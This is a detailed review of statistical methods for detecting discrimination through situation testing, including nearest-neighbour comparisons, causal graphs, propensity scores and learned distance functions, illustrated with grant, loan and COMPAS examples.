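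Economists call this included-variable bias, which occurs when a control variable already reflects some of the discrimination. It can affect any attribute that depends on somebody's judgement, such as a manager's performance rating in a test of promotions. Leaving the attribute out is easy when it is part of the decision under test, as here, but harder when it comes from an earlier decision and also contains real information about merit.

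Swiss grant scores give some reason to suspect gender discrimination. *Gender and other potential biases in peer review* (Severin, Martins and colleagues, 2020) analysed 38,250 reviews for the Swiss National Science Foundation, whose reviewers knew the applicants' gender. Male applicants scored 0.18 points higher than female applicants on a six-point scale, and 0.08 points higher after adjustment for factors such as field, age and affiliation. The remaining gap could reflect bias or differences in quality that the adjustment missed.

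In *Homophily in grant evaluations*, Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub (2026) held proposal quality constant by comparing the scores that different reviewers gave to the same proposal, using 37,073 applications to the European Research Council. After adjusting for how lenient each reviewer generally was, they found that first-stage reviewers scored projects led by someone of their own gender 0.024 points higher on a five-point scale. This method cannot detect a bias that male and female reviewers share, and it would not work on the Italian records if each proposal had only one reviewer.

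Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub think an effect of this size is unlikely to change final decisions. Under the much stricter Italian rule, however, losing one point meant rejection.

Biased scores would also distort a test of the interviews. Everyone interviewed had 40 points and so would look equally good, but if reviewers had demanded more of women, the women interviewed would have been better than the men on average. Equal success at the interview would then be a sign of discrimination. In Programme 1, the ministry funded 17 of the 31 women interviewed (55%) and 25 of the 43 men (58%).

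The attributes that Romei and colleagues did use may have similar problems. *Accounting for gender research performance differences in ranking universities* (2018) describes the "Matilda effect", in which joint papers appear without the names of women who worked on them. If this had happened to a woman who applied with 12 publications, she would have done more research than her record showed. Matching her with men with 12 publications would compare her with weaker candidates and could hide discrimination.

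### What the records left out

The ministry had announced two evaluation criteria. According to MIUR's *Futuro in Ricerca*, a set of slides about the call, the first was the relevance or originality of the expected results, together with the novelty of the methods, and the second was the applicants' scientific competence. None of the 26 attributes measures originality. The comparison also left out what applicants wrote about their objectives, the scientific background and the planned research, for which they had up to 16,000 characters each.

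The records measured competence by the number of publications, without citations or any measure of journal quality. In the regressions for the whole programmes, this number had almost no relation to whether a proposal passed. Two proposals could therefore match closely on field, budget and publications and still differ in what the reviewers cared about. The gap in Programme 2 would exaggerate discrimination if men's proposals were better on average in ways the records missed, and understate it if women's were. Romei and colleagues acknowledge that a large diff may result from gender or from missing variables, and wanted better data on applicants' productivity and professional networks.

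MIUR's *Decreto Direttoriale 27 settembre 2010 n. 584/ric* (2010) changed the scheme for the next call. Two reviewers assessed each proposal, with a third if they could not agree, and a ranking replaced the requirement for a perfect score. Applicants who had scored at least 38 out of 40 in 2008 without winning a grant could get three extra points, whatever their gender. These changes addressed some of Maurino's complaints, but they could not have been a response to the discrimination study, which came more than two years later. The study reports no action by the ministry or a court. Its records were anonymous, so the researchers could not have told any of the flagged women about their results.

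## Using causal analysis to decide who is comparable

In the Italian study, nine budget figures counted far more in the distance function than the number of publications, and the data included no measure of originality. A better distance function would use every attribute that influences a decision and no others. Since 2016, researchers have used causal analysis to try to identify those attributes.

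### Irrelevant attributes and missing causes

Zhang and Wu (2017), in *Anti-discrimination learning*, illustrate the trouble with irrelevant attributes using an invented university. It selects applicants by major and test score, and perhaps by gender, but its file also contains their height and weight:

| Applicant | Gender | Major | Score | Height | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
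| 1 (complainant) | Woman | Computer science | B | Low | Low | Rejected |
| 2 | Man | Computer science | B | High | High | Admitted |
| 3 | Woman | Computer science | A | Low | Low | Rejected |
| 4 | Man | Computer science | A | Medium | Medium | Admitted |
| 5 | Woman | Computer science | C | Low | Medium | Rejected |
| 6 | Man | Computer science | C | High | Medium | Rejected |
| 7 | Man | Electrical engineering | B | Low | Low | Rejected |

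Suppose the program counts mismatches and k is 1. The nearest woman is Applicant 3 and the nearest man is Applicant 7, each of whom differs from the complainant in one attribute. The university rejected both, so diff is zero. If the program ignores height and weight, the nearest man is Applicant 2, who has the same major and score as the complainant and was admitted, so diff is 1. Height and weight are especially harmful here because they differ between the sexes, so including them leads the program to pick men with a build similar to the complainant's instead of men with the same qualifications.

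A missing cause can do as much damage. Suppose two banks both take account of applicants' existing debts, which the records omit. The program finds 50 women and 50 men who match a complainant perfectly on everything in the file:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate for men: heavy debts, others | 60%, 10% | 60%, 10% |
| Refusal rate for women: heavy debts, others | 60%, 10% | 80%, 30% |
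| Women with heavy debts | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Men with heavy debts | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Women refused | 20 | 20 |
| Men refused | 10 | 20 |
| diff | 0.20 | 0 |

Bank A treats men and women alike, but its diff is well above a threshold of 0.10. Bank B refuses women 20 percentage points more often than men with the same level of debt, yet its diff is zero. Statisticians call debt a confounder here because it influences the decision and is more common in one group.

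Matching on every available column reduces the risk of leaving out a cause, but it also brings in more columns like height and weight and leaves fewer close matches. The analyst therefore needs a way to choose which columns to match on.

### Choosing attributes with a causal graph

*Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) proposed deciding who is comparable with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each attribute to whatever it directly influences. A program can learn such a graph from the records by testing which attributes remain related when others are held fixed. At the invented university, tall applicants may get in more often simply because men do. If height makes no difference among applicants of the same sex, major and score, the program draws no arrow from height to admission.

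The program then keeps only the direct causes of the decision, apart from the protected characteristic, and drops indirect causes as well as irrelevant attributes. For example, the quality of an applicant's school may affect the decision only through the test score, so there is no need to match on school as well as score. Zhang and Wu report a proof that, if the graph is right, people who match on the direct causes show the same gap in treatment as people who match on every attribute. The analyst can therefore ignore the other attributes, which leaves many more people to compare.

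Next, the program weights each direct cause by its effect on the decision. Let q be the complainant's values for these attributes, and q′ another applicant's. For attribute number k, the causal effect is

CE(qₖ, q′ₖ) = P(admission | do(q)) − P(admission | do(q, with q′ₖ in place of qₖ)).

The word "do" means that we imagine setting the attributes to these values, which may give a different result from looking at people who happen to have them. If no unrecorded factor interferes, the program can calculate each term from the records by averaging the admission rates of women and men with those values, weighted by each sex's share of all applicants.

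The distance multiplies each causal effect by the ordinary difference between the two values, written VD, and adds up the results:

d = |CE(q₁, q′₁) × VD(q₁, q′₁)| + … + |CE(qₙ, q′ₙ) × VD(qₙ, q′ₙ)|.

Suppose the university admits 50% of computer scientists with a B, like the complainant. With invented admission rates for three other kinds of applicant, the distances are:

| Male applicant | Admission rate for such applicants | Causal effect | Value difference | Distance |
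|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, A | 60% | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Computer science, C | 10% | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Electrical engineering, B | 30% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |

The 2011 formula puts the man with an A and the man with a C equally far from the complainant, while the causal formula puts the man with an A much closer. This seems right if a C is practically a fail.

The last two rows look odd. Changing the complainant's score to a C would hurt her chances twice as much as changing her major, yet the two men are equally distant from her, because the formula also multiplies by the value difference. Zhang and Wu defend the product as letting each quantity weight the other. But the causal effect already measures how much a difference matters to the decision, and it isn't clear what the second factor adds. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) calls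 the distance unnecessarily complex and objects that the program must recompute the effects for every pair of people. An analyst with categorical data could avoid most of that work by storing the effects in a table, but explaining the formula to the parties in a dispute would be harder.

The rest of the method works like the 2011 version, with a threshold that the survey gives as typically 5%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a real dataset and report good accuracy and efficiency. As with the 2011 experiments, however, such a test can't show how many flags are correct. The example of the invented university is a better argument for the method.

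#### A cause need not be a lawful reason

A graph can show which attributes influenced a decision, but not which of them the law allows. The survey gives the example of an employer who considers applicants' education and also prefers people with mechanical hobbies. Education is a legitimate criterion, while the hobby is a proxy for gender. Both are direct causes of the decision, so the program would match on both. It would compare a woman without a mechanical hobby with men without one, and might find that the employer treats them all equally badly. The program would also match on the diploma in *Griggs*, probably giving it a large weight.

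In the Italian grants, the reviewers' total score was the only direct cause of passing, so the program would match on it and drop every other attribute. Romei and colleagues rightly left it out. Someone still has to decide which attributes are admissible, and a causal graph is useful mainly for shortening that list afterwards.

#### How much better would she have to be?

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness through Equality of Effort*, use the same selection of attributes to measure a different gap, the difference in effort required of each group. For each group, they estimate the lowest value of an attribute an applicant can improve, such as a credit score, at which people like the complainant would reach a given chance of approval. If similar women need a score of 720 for an 80% chance and similar men need 680, the gap in effort is 40 points.

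This is more useful to a rejected applicant than a diff of 0.2, because it gives her something to aim for as well as grounds for complaint. But the analyst also has to estimate how approval would change at credit scores that few similar people may have, and assume that raising the score would itself change the lender's decision.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* uses a structural causal model, a graph with equations attached, to change the complainant's attributes before searching for neighbours. Lenders and Calders learn the weights from data without a graph.

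### Giving more weight to men whose records resemble women's

Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning*, object that causal graphs need an expert's help and become impractical when there are many attributes. They use propensity scores instead. A person's propensity score, e, is the estimated probability that someone with their record belongs to the protected group. If four in five people with a given record are women, everyone with that record has a score of 0.8, including the men.

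The method begins with the complainant's k nearest neighbours of either sex. It then reweights the men so that, taken together, they have the same mix of attributes as the women. Each man gets the weight

w = e / (1 − e).

A man with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 4, because he represents four women with similar records. A man with a score of 0.5 has a weight of 1. The program subtracts the men's weighted refusal rate from the women's unweighted rate.

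In Qureshi and colleagues' own example, k is 15. The lender refused four of the seven women and three of the eight men, so the unweighted gap is 4/7 − 3/8 = 0.196. If the three refused men all have scores of 0.5, the result depends on the five who got loans:

| Score of the five approved men | Weight of each | Men's weighted refusal rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 0.196 |
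| 0.8 | 4 | 3/23 = 0.130 | 0.441 |
| 0 | 0 | 3/3 = 1 | −0.429 |

The same fifteen decisions can therefore look like severe discrimination against women or like favouritism towards them. The bottom row is an extreme case, since people with similar records should have similar scores. When the neighbours are close to the complainant, the weights are nearly equal and make little difference. The correction matters when some neighbours are poor matches, but then a few people can dominate the result. One man with a score of 0.95 has a weight of 19 and would outweigh seven men with scores of 0.5. Because the method doesn't search each group separately, all fifteen neighbours might also be women, leaving no men to compare them with.

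Qureshi and colleagues estimate the scores using logistic regression on attributes related to both sex and the decision. They leave out any attribute that almost identifies a person's sex, because it would push the scores to 0 or 1. They say the method requires no human intervention, but they leave it to an expert to decide how strong the relationship must be.

They tried the method on Adult and on a second dataset of American incomes, Census Income, with women as the protected group and an income above $50,000 as the good outcome. People whose records resembled men's had high incomes much more often than people whose records resembled women's. But at most levels of the propensity score, men also did better than women with similar scores, especially in Census Income.

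The unweighted gap was larger than the weighted one at almost every level in both files. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the unweighted measure overstates discrimination. This is plausible, because some of the men and women it compares differ in ways that affect income. But the larger gap doesn't prove it, because nobody knows the true amount of discrimination in either file, and the weighted measure could be too low.

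They also used regression trees, which sort people into subgroups with similar values, to describe where the gaps were widest. Among women in Census Income, the first split was by occupation, with average weighted gaps of 13.5 percentage points in one group and 25.8 in the other. The worst-affected subgroup had an average gap of 35.6 points. As with the 2011 experiments on Adult, these are differences in income, not one employer's decisions.

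Zhang and Wu are sceptical of propensity scores because adjusting for a score can increase the error as well as reduce it, and adding more attributes does not make the method safe. For example, adjusting for current rank in a study of promotions can hide discrimination if the company held women to a higher standard when promoting them to that rank, the same problem as with the Italian interviews. The analyst has to know how people obtained their rank to decide whether to adjust for it. So an analyst who uses propensity scores doesn't have to draw a causal graph, but still needs the knowledge required to draw one.

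### Tests on altered records

None of these experiments could count errors, because nobody knew who the true victims were. In *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms*, Pappadà and Pauli (2022) therefore altered real records so that they knew what had changed. They used the Adult dataset and two files from New York, one on the supervision of 40,704 people on parole and the other on the custody levels of 7,458 inmates. The protected group in all three was non-white people.

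They compared the 2011 measure, using k = 32, to their own measure based on coarsened exact matching. This method divides numbers such as age into bands, then matches only people who share every band and category. Their score for a person is that person's outcome (1 if good, 0 if bad) minus the share of matched unprotected people who had the good outcome. A negative score suggests discrimination.

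Exact matches run out quickly as the number of attributes grows, so the program adds attributes one at a time, in random order. When a person no longer has a match, it keeps the score from the last stage that had one. It repeats this with many orders and averages the scores. Everyone gets a score this way, but a very unusual person's score may rest on only one or two attributes.

Pappadà and Pauli altered the data in three ways:

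- To remove discrimination, they predicted outcomes from every attribute except race and used the predictions to generate new outcomes. In other versions, they kept the outcomes and shuffled race at random among some or all of the records.
- To add discrimination, they changed good outcomes to bad ones for 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the protected group. In some versions they also changed bad outcomes to good ones for the same percentage of white people.
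- To test the effect of an irrelevant attribute, they added a variable that was correlated with race but had no influence on the outcome. The correlation was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

In the Adult dataset, the matching scores differed between the original records and those without discrimination, and fell further as the researchers added discrimination. The neighbour measure changed less. The researchers then repaired the altered records by reversing the outcomes of people with extreme scores, and tested how well a decision tree classified people afterwards. With few exceptions, the matching method led to more correct predictions and fewer false negatives in Adult. They conclude that their measure outperforms existing ones in some cases.

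Part of this advantage arises because the matching score includes the person's own outcome, while diff leaves it out. If a lender tossed a coin for every applicant, each rejected member of the protected group would have a matching score of about −0.5, although group membership made no difference. Diff would be about zero on average. The matching score also changes whenever a researcher reverses the person's outcome. Diff changes only if the neighbours' outcomes change, and reversing 5% of the protected group's outcomes would affect fewer than two of 32 neighbours on average. The test therefore shows a real weakness in the 2011 method, which was never likely to detect such isolated mistreatment, but it does not show that the matching score can distinguish discrimination from bad luck.

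Shuffling race among all the records also makes the test easy, because it removes the differences between the groups in age, education and occupation, and therefore the confounding that makes real cases difficult. Generating new outcomes from the other attributes is a better test, because the groups still differ in those attributes.

The irrelevant variable affected diff, the older method, less than it affected the matching scores. This looks like an advantage for diff, because a variable with no influence on the outcome ought to make little difference to a comparison, but Pappadà and Pauli present the matching scores' stronger reaction as sensitivity. They are also inconsistent about the direction of the effect, first expecting that including the variable will lower discrimination scores and later reporting stronger discrimination "as expected".

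The most useful result of such a simulation would be a count of right and wrong flags. Suppose researchers turn 100 approvals into refusals in a file that already contains 900 legitimate refusals of protected people. If a program flags 200 people, including 60 of the 100, it has found 60% of the victims, but 70% of its flags are wrong. Pappadà and Pauli focus on the distribution of scores and on predictions after the repair, which are less useful for judging whether an individual flag is right.

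### Causes that nobody recorded

Neither a causal graph nor a propensity score would have helped with the two banks, because the records did not include debts. Zhang and colleagues assume that no unrecorded factor influences two or more of the recorded attributes. Zhang and Wu acknowledge that ignoring such factors can lead to wrong conclusions, and that when they exist, the data may not determine the causal effects. Qureshi and colleagues concede that their method can adjust for an unrecorded attribute only if that attribute is correlated with recorded ones.

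Qureshi and colleagues say that adjusting for department confirms that there is no evidence of discrimination against women at Berkeley, but Kruskal's objection about unrecorded factors applies to this adjustment as much as to the original one.

An analyst can at least work out how strong a missing cause would have to be to explain a gap. If people either have the cause or lack it, and it affects both sexes equally, the gap it creates is its effect on the refusal rate multiplied by the difference in how common it is among women and men. At Bank A, heavy debts raised the refusal rate by 50 percentage points and were 40 points more common among the women, which explains the whole diff of 0.20 (0.5 × 0.4). To explain the diff of 0.375 in the earlier example of a refused loan, debts with the same effect would have to be 75 points more common among the women, for instance if six of the eight women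 and none of the men had them. If a bank offers this explanation, the complainant can ask whether the bank's own files support it.

### Graphs that the data cannot settle

Even when the records include every cause, different causal graphs may fit them equally well. Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *Exposing the probabilistic causal structure of discrimination*, give the example of three attributes in a chain. If A influences B and B influences C, then A and C are related, but not among people with the same value of B. The same is true if C influences B and B influences A, so no amount of data on these three attributes alone can determine which graph is right.

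Knowing the order of events helps determine which way the arrows in a causal graph point. Bonchi and colleagues build their graphs on the rule that a cause must come before its effect and make it more likely. A lender's decision comes after everything on the application form, so any arrow between the two must point towards the decision. Zhang and colleagues' selection step needs only the direct causes of the decision, so this ordering makes it less vulnerable to wrongly directed arrows than methods that need the direction of every arrow.

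Those causes can still be hard to find when two attributes nearly always occur together. Suppose almost all the part-time workers who apply to a bank are women, almost all the full-time workers are men, and the bank refuses most part-time workers. The records contain too few part-time men and full-time women to show whether the bank objects to the working hours or to the sex. The program may draw the arrow to the bank's decision from either attribute, and a handful of cases could determine which. If it picks working hours, it will match applicants on them and probably find no discrimination.

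Small datasets cause a similar problem, because a test may miss a weak cause and the program will then leave it out. An analyst who is unsure which causal graph is right can repeat the comparison with each plausible one. If a case is flagged under only one graph, the result depends on an assumption that the other side may well dispute.

### People who never applied

Records of decisions include only people who applied, which can distort the comparison before any matching starts. Bonchi and colleagues describe a credit file in which women are refused more often because they have lower incomes. The lower incomes may be partly an accident of which women are in the file, but identical records can also arise if being a woman lowers a person's income, an effect Bonchi and colleagues would want to detect as indirect discrimination.

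Selection can also hide direct discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses 20% of men who have a guarantor and 60% of men who don't. For women, the rates are 40% and 80%. The file doesn't record guarantors. Half the men who apply have one, so the lender refuses 40% of male applicants overall. Women have heard that this lender is hard on them, and apply only if they have a guarantor. The lender therefore refuses 40% of female applicants too, and diff is zero.

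The opposite can happen if a lender advertises to women who would not otherwise have applied. If these women have weaker finances in ways that the file doesn't show, their refusals will raise diff even if the lender treats everybody alike. An analyst who looked only at diff would then think worse of this lender than of one that hadn't advertised to them.

Women whom the branch staff talked out of applying do not appear in the file, so no program can flag them. Live testers could find out what the staff tell such women, because a test begins with the first enquiry.

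## Learning from data how much each attribute should count

Zhang and colleagues weight attributes by their causal effects, but this requires a causal graph, which experts may not have and a program may get wrong. Lenders and Calders (2021), in *Learning a Fair Distance Function for Situation Testing*, instead learn the weights directly from past decisions. An attribute gets a high weight if people with different outcomes usually differ on it and people with the same outcome usually don't. People who differ on a low-weight attribute can still count as a close match. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) calls such people "comparable" rather than similar, because they may differ in ways that don't matter for the task.

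### How an attribute earns its weight

The distance between two people, x and y, is

d(x, y) = √[w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(x₂ − y₂)² + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ)²].

A category with several values becomes several yes-or-no attributes. Let S be the average squared distance between two people with the same outcome, and D the average between two people with different outcomes. The program calculates both separately within the protected group (p) and the unprotected group (u), then looks for the weights, none of them negative, that minimise

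Sₚ + Sᵤ − Dₚ − Dᵤ + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

The first four terms favour weights that put people with the same outcome close together and people with different outcomes far apart. The last term penalises large weights, so an attribute that doesn't help separate the outcomes gets a weight near zero.

Each attribute's weight can be calculated separately. For each of the two groups, the calculation takes the average squared gap on that attribute between people with different outcomes and subtracts the average squared gap between people with the same outcome. The weight is the sum of these two differences divided by 2λ, or zero if the sum is negative. If a lender refused exactly half of a group, that group's difference equals the square of the gap between the attribute's average for approved people and its average for refused people.

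The method splits the data by group to handle attributes that stand in for the protected one. At Zhang and Wu's invented university, for example, height may be related to admission only through sex. Admitted women are then no taller on average than rejected women, and the same is true of men, so height gets no weight. Lenders (2024) proves the general result in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, a doctoral thesis that includes the 2021 method. If an attribute adds no information about the outcome once we know a person's group, its contributions to S and D cancel, leaving only the penalty, which is smallest when the weight is zero.

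Calculating each weight separately also has drawbacks. Two attributes that record nearly the same thing both get full weight, so the method would not have corrected for the overlapping budget figures in the Italian grants study. It can also miss an important attribute. Suppose applicants' ages are distributed symmetrically, and a bank approves the middle half and refuses the youngest and oldest quarters. The approved and refused applicants then have the same average age, so age gets a weight of zero even though it decides every case.

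### Comparing only with the unprotected group

Lenders also leaves out neighbours from the protected group, so a rejected woman's score is the share of her k nearest men who got the good outcome. This follows live situation tests, which compare an applicant with people from the other group. Lenders acknowledges that a high score can then arise without discrimination. If an employer makes offers to 80% of equally capable men and women, for example, every rejected woman scores about 0.8.

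The threshold is supposed to correct for this. The program calculates the same score for each rejected man and sets t at the upper whisker of a boxplot of these scores, roughly the highest score that isn't an outlier. In this example, rejected men also score about 0.8, so the program flags a woman only if her score is clearly higher.

To choose k, Lenders assumes that nobody discriminated against the men, so their recorded outcomes are correct. The program tries k = 10, 20, 30 and 40 and keeps the value that best predicts men's outcomes from those of similar men. This is a clever approach, because no file records who suffered discrimination. Lenders chooses λ in the same way, but that seems unnecessary, because λ changes every weight by the same factor and so can't change who is nearest.

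### Simulated wages and real incomes

Lenders and Calders tested the method on simulated employees whose wages depended on their skills and working hours. They then changed some women's wages from high to low, choosing only women who had neither a high skill level nor long hours. They also added one, four or seven attributes that depended only on sex. Each experiment used 3,500 records for training, 500 for choosing the settings and ten test sets of 500.

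When seven of the nine attributes are irrelevant, an equal-weight distance is mostly noise. Lenders reports that the learned distance did better than the earlier ones, especially with several irrelevant attributes. All the methods did worse when men also worked longer hours than women, because good matches were scarcer. The test favours the learned weights, since the irrelevant attributes are the kind that the proof covers and the men's outcomes really were free of discrimination.

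On the Adult dataset, where nobody knows the right answers, Lenders looked at the ten nearest women that each distance picked for two people:

| Attribute | Person's value | Equal weights | Causal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1: doctorate | Yes | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Person 1: weekly hours | 38 | 42.6 | 55.9 | 41.6 |
| Person 1: government job | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
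| Person 2: capital gain | 5,455 | 1,956 | 4,202 | 5,092 |
| Person 2: age | 42 | 41.5 | 36.4 | 35.6 |
| Person 2: divorced | Yes | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The learned weights produce matches that are closer on education and capital gain but less similar in age and marital status. That looks sensible for predicting income. But being married ranked fifth among the learned weights, above weekly hours, even though no employer should pay people more for being married.

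### A distance limit in place of k

Iritie and Lenders (2024), in *From Laws to Algorithms*, keep the learned weights but object to comparing everyone with the same number of people. A fixed k includes distant people when someone's record is unusual, and leaves out people who are just as close as those it includes when the record is ordinary. Iritie and Lenders therefore compare each person with everyone within a distance m and bring back the protected neighbours, so their discrimination score is diff with a distance limit.

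They also calculate the same gap around each member of the unprotected group who got the good outcome, and call it favouritism. A revised distance handles ordered categories and numbers together. They use a significance test at the 5% level instead of a threshold.

Their data came from COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. They treated a medium or high score as the bad outcome and compared black defendants with white ones. They set m at the highest nearest-neighbour distance that wasn't an outlier, about 0.008. For one 45-year-old black defendant with 38 prior offences, the nearest white defendant was 56 and had 17. The distance was 0.14, so even k = 1 would have produced a poor comparison.

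Being strict about similarity leaves few results. Of the people eligible for a score, about 17% had no near neighbours, 44% failed the conditions for the test, and 27% had a gap that wasn't significant. Only 12% received a score, and their average score was 0.31. That average is too high to represent everyone eligible, because the program had already discarded the small gaps.

The new method flagged 221 black defendants, while the 2021 method flagged nobody. Iritie and Lenders calculated the old threshold as 1.12, which no share can reach. This is partly due to how they calculated it, since a boxplot's whisker normally ends at an observed value and so could not exceed 1. But their main objection is sound, because the old threshold assumes that the unprotected group's outcomes are fair. If some white defendants got low scores through favouritism, those scores are a bad standard for everyone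 else.

The weights themselves are a bigger worry. The two most important attributes were "is_recid" and "r_charge_degree", which Iritie and Lenders describe as the defendant's prior offence history and its severity. In the file that the news organisation ProPublica compiled, both fields concern a new offence after the COMPAS assessment, so the tool could not have used them. The program gave them high weights because people with high scores reoffended more often. The 221 flags therefore depend on matching defendants by what they did after the assessment.

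#### Comparison with conditional demographic parity

Conditional demographic parity requires equal outcome rates among people who are alike on lawful attributes. Iritie and Lenders cite a 2021 proposal to make it the baseline for EU law, and argue that their measure better meets the legal requirement for similar comparators. In the COMPAS data, the racial gap was about 24 percentage points overall and 19 after adjusting for the number of prior offences, which is only one of several relevant attributes.

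An analyst can use more attributes by sorting people into clusters, but this can separate similar people who fall on either side of a cluster's boundary. If one cluster ends at an income of €3,000, a woman who earns €3,050 is compared with men who earn €6,000 and not with a man who earns €2,950. Iritie and Lenders found that eight clusters fitted the COMPAS data best, but these scored only 0.46 on a measure of separation where anything below 0.51 counts as poor. Gaps within the clusters ranged from 12 to 25 points. In three clusters, their own method found nobody with a significant gap.

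They are right that clusters are poor evidence about a named person. But conditional parity uses every record, while their method gives no result for 88% of the people it could have scored. An official who wants to know whether a tool treats black defendants worse in general would learn more from the clusters. As they acknowledge, the limit m also needs checking by hand, because it is based on the distances in the file, and a file full of isolated people will produce a high limit.

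### Distances between categories

In the 2011 distance, any two different job titles are equally far apart. Famiani, Peiretti and Pensa (2024), in *Interpretable Fair Distance Learning for Categorical Data*, a method from the University of Turin, learn how far apart they are from the other attributes. Two titles are close if they are about equally common at each level of experience, for example. With experience as the only attribute for comparison, the distance between titles a and b is

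d(a, b) = √[Σ (P(a | v) − P(b | v))² / m],

where v runs through the m levels of experience and P(a | v) is the share of people at that level who applied for job a.

Their example has 16 applicants for technology jobs. Of the six with high experience, one applied as a data scientist, one as a cybersecurity analyst and three as software engineers. Of the seven with medium experience, one applied as a data scientist, two as cybersecurity analysts and one as a software engineer. None of the three with low experience applied for these jobs. The distance between data scientist and cybersecurity analyst is therefore √[(1/7)² / 3], or 0.08, and between data scientist and software engineer √[(2/6)² / 3], or 0.19.

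Before this step, the program has to choose which attributes to use. It gives each one the score

(1 − α) × R + α × (1 − G),

where R measures how much the attribute reveals about job titles, G how much it reveals about gender, and α how strictly to penalise stand-ins for gender. In the example, α is 0.99. Experience scores 0.97 and part-time work 0.89, and the program keeps only experience because the average is 0.93. If it keeps several attributes, those more closely tied to gender count for less.

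Anyone can check these distances by counting applicants, which is an advantage in a dispute. But the distances depend on how popular the jobs are as well as how similar they are. If one job attracts ten times as many applicants as another, with exactly the same mix of experience, the formula still gives a distance above zero between them.

Famiani and colleagues illustrate the correction with a male analyst. The original method matched him most closely with a male data scientist, while the corrected one matches him with a female analyst. She has the same job title, experience and working hours, so any distance that leaves out gender would place them close together. She is also the more interesting comparison for situation testing, because he was hired and she wasn't.

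They tested the method on Adult and two other datasets, using the learned distances to predict outcomes with k = 23. The predictions were fairer than those made with the uncorrected distances and only slightly less accurate. On Adult, the predictions were still very unequal. The ratio between the groups' rates of predicted high income stayed below about 0.26 for sex and 0.01 for race, where 1 would be equality. None of these experiments tested whether the distances identify victims of discrimination.

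### How two weights can reverse a finding

A bank refuses a loan to a woman who works part-time and earns €4,500 a month. The records contain only income and working hours. Incomes range from €1,000 to €6,000, and the program divides differences in income by this range. The bank has refused half the applicants of each sex.

Part-timers make up 70% of refused women and 20% of approved women, and 55% of refused men and 5% of approved men. The gap is 0.5 for each sex, so working hours earn 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Approved women earn €1,000 more than refused women on average, and approved men €500 more than refused men, so income earns 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. The learned weights are therefore in the ratio of ten to one. Here are the squared distances with these weights, and with the two weights swapped:

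| Man | Income | Hours | Decision | Hours 10, income 1 | Hours 1, income 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €4,000 | Full-time | Approved | 10.01 | 1.1 |
| B | €5,500 | Full-time | Approved | 10.04 | 1.4 |
| C | €3,000 | Full-time | Approved | 10.09 | 1.9 |
| D | €2,000 | Part-time | Approved | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| E | €1,500 | Part-time | Refused | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| F | €1,000 | Part-time | Refused | 0.49 | 4.9 |

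Suppose k is 3 and the three nearest women are the same under both sets of weights. All three are part-timers with similar incomes, and the bank refused two of them. With the learned weights, the nearest men are D, E and F, and diff is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0. With the weights swapped, the nearest men are A, B and C, and diff is 2/3 − 0 ≈ 0.67.

### Learning from decisions that may be biased

A test that uses the learned weights clears the bank because the bank also treats part-time men harshly. But the woman is partly disputing whether the bank may count part-time work against people. Such a rule may be indirect discrimination, yet the test, like one based on a causal graph, counts whatever the bank relied on as relevant, whether or not that was lawful.

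Splitting the data by sex doesn't help here, because hours predict refusal within each sex. It also wouldn't help to learn only from the men's decisions in the hope of keeping bias against women out of the weights, because the ratio would rise from 10 to 25.

The objection is weaker when the bank applies the bad criterion only to women. If it refuses mothers but approves fathers, the program learns from the women's half of the data to give having children some weight. It then compares a refused mother with fathers and finds the difference. So the split lets the program detect prejudice based on group membership, if the records contain enough comparable men, but not a suspect rule that the bank applies to everybody.

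Lenders has two other safeguards. First, a person chooses the admissible attributes before the program learns anything, and could exclude working hours. That works, but it leaves the hardest judgement to a person. Lenders's discussion of postcodes shows how hard it can be, since a postcode may indicate an applicant's finances or may let a lender discriminate by race. Second, a human auditor decides whether the neighbours are similar enough. An auditor would probably notice that the program had matched a woman on €4,500 with men on €2,000 or less, but a bad match would be much harder to spot in a file with forty attributes.

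The Turin method avoids the circularity because it doesn't use the hiring decisions, but for the same reason it can't be used to find out which attributes influenced them.

Researchers could measure how much biased decisions distort the weights. *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* introduces a dataset with both a fair and a biased version of each outcome, meant to be a more realistic test than simulated data. An analyst could learn weights from the biased outcomes, use them to flag people as possible victims of discrimination, and count the mistakes using the fair outcomes.

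### Who should set the weights

An alternative is to learn the distance from people's judgments. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision*, had 20 Americans who had served on juries rate the same 200 defendants, and learned distances from their ratings. These distances were only slightly better than an unweighted one at predicting a defendant's rating from those of similar defendants, but clearly better at identifying which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third's.

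The jurors disagreed widely. Among defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, one juror would have granted bail to 76.5% and another to none. Their bail decisions were right 62.4% of the time, judged by whether the defendant reoffended within two years. They also saw each defendant's demographic details, so the learned distances may reflect their prejudices. Lenders objects that human ratings are inconsistent, open to bias and slow to collect. The first two objections seem right, but the third is weak because the jurors needed about 71 minutes each, which is little work for a case that may affect thousands of people.

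A regulator may find it easier to recognise an unfair decision than to state a formula for fairness. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, by Gillen, Jung and colleagues, describes an algorithm that learns from a regulator who only points out violations, without saying how serious they are. The number of violations grows with the logarithm of the number of decisions, so going from a thousand decisions to a million would roughly double it. The method suits a regulator who supervises a lender continuously, but is less useful to a woman complaining about a decision the lender has already made.

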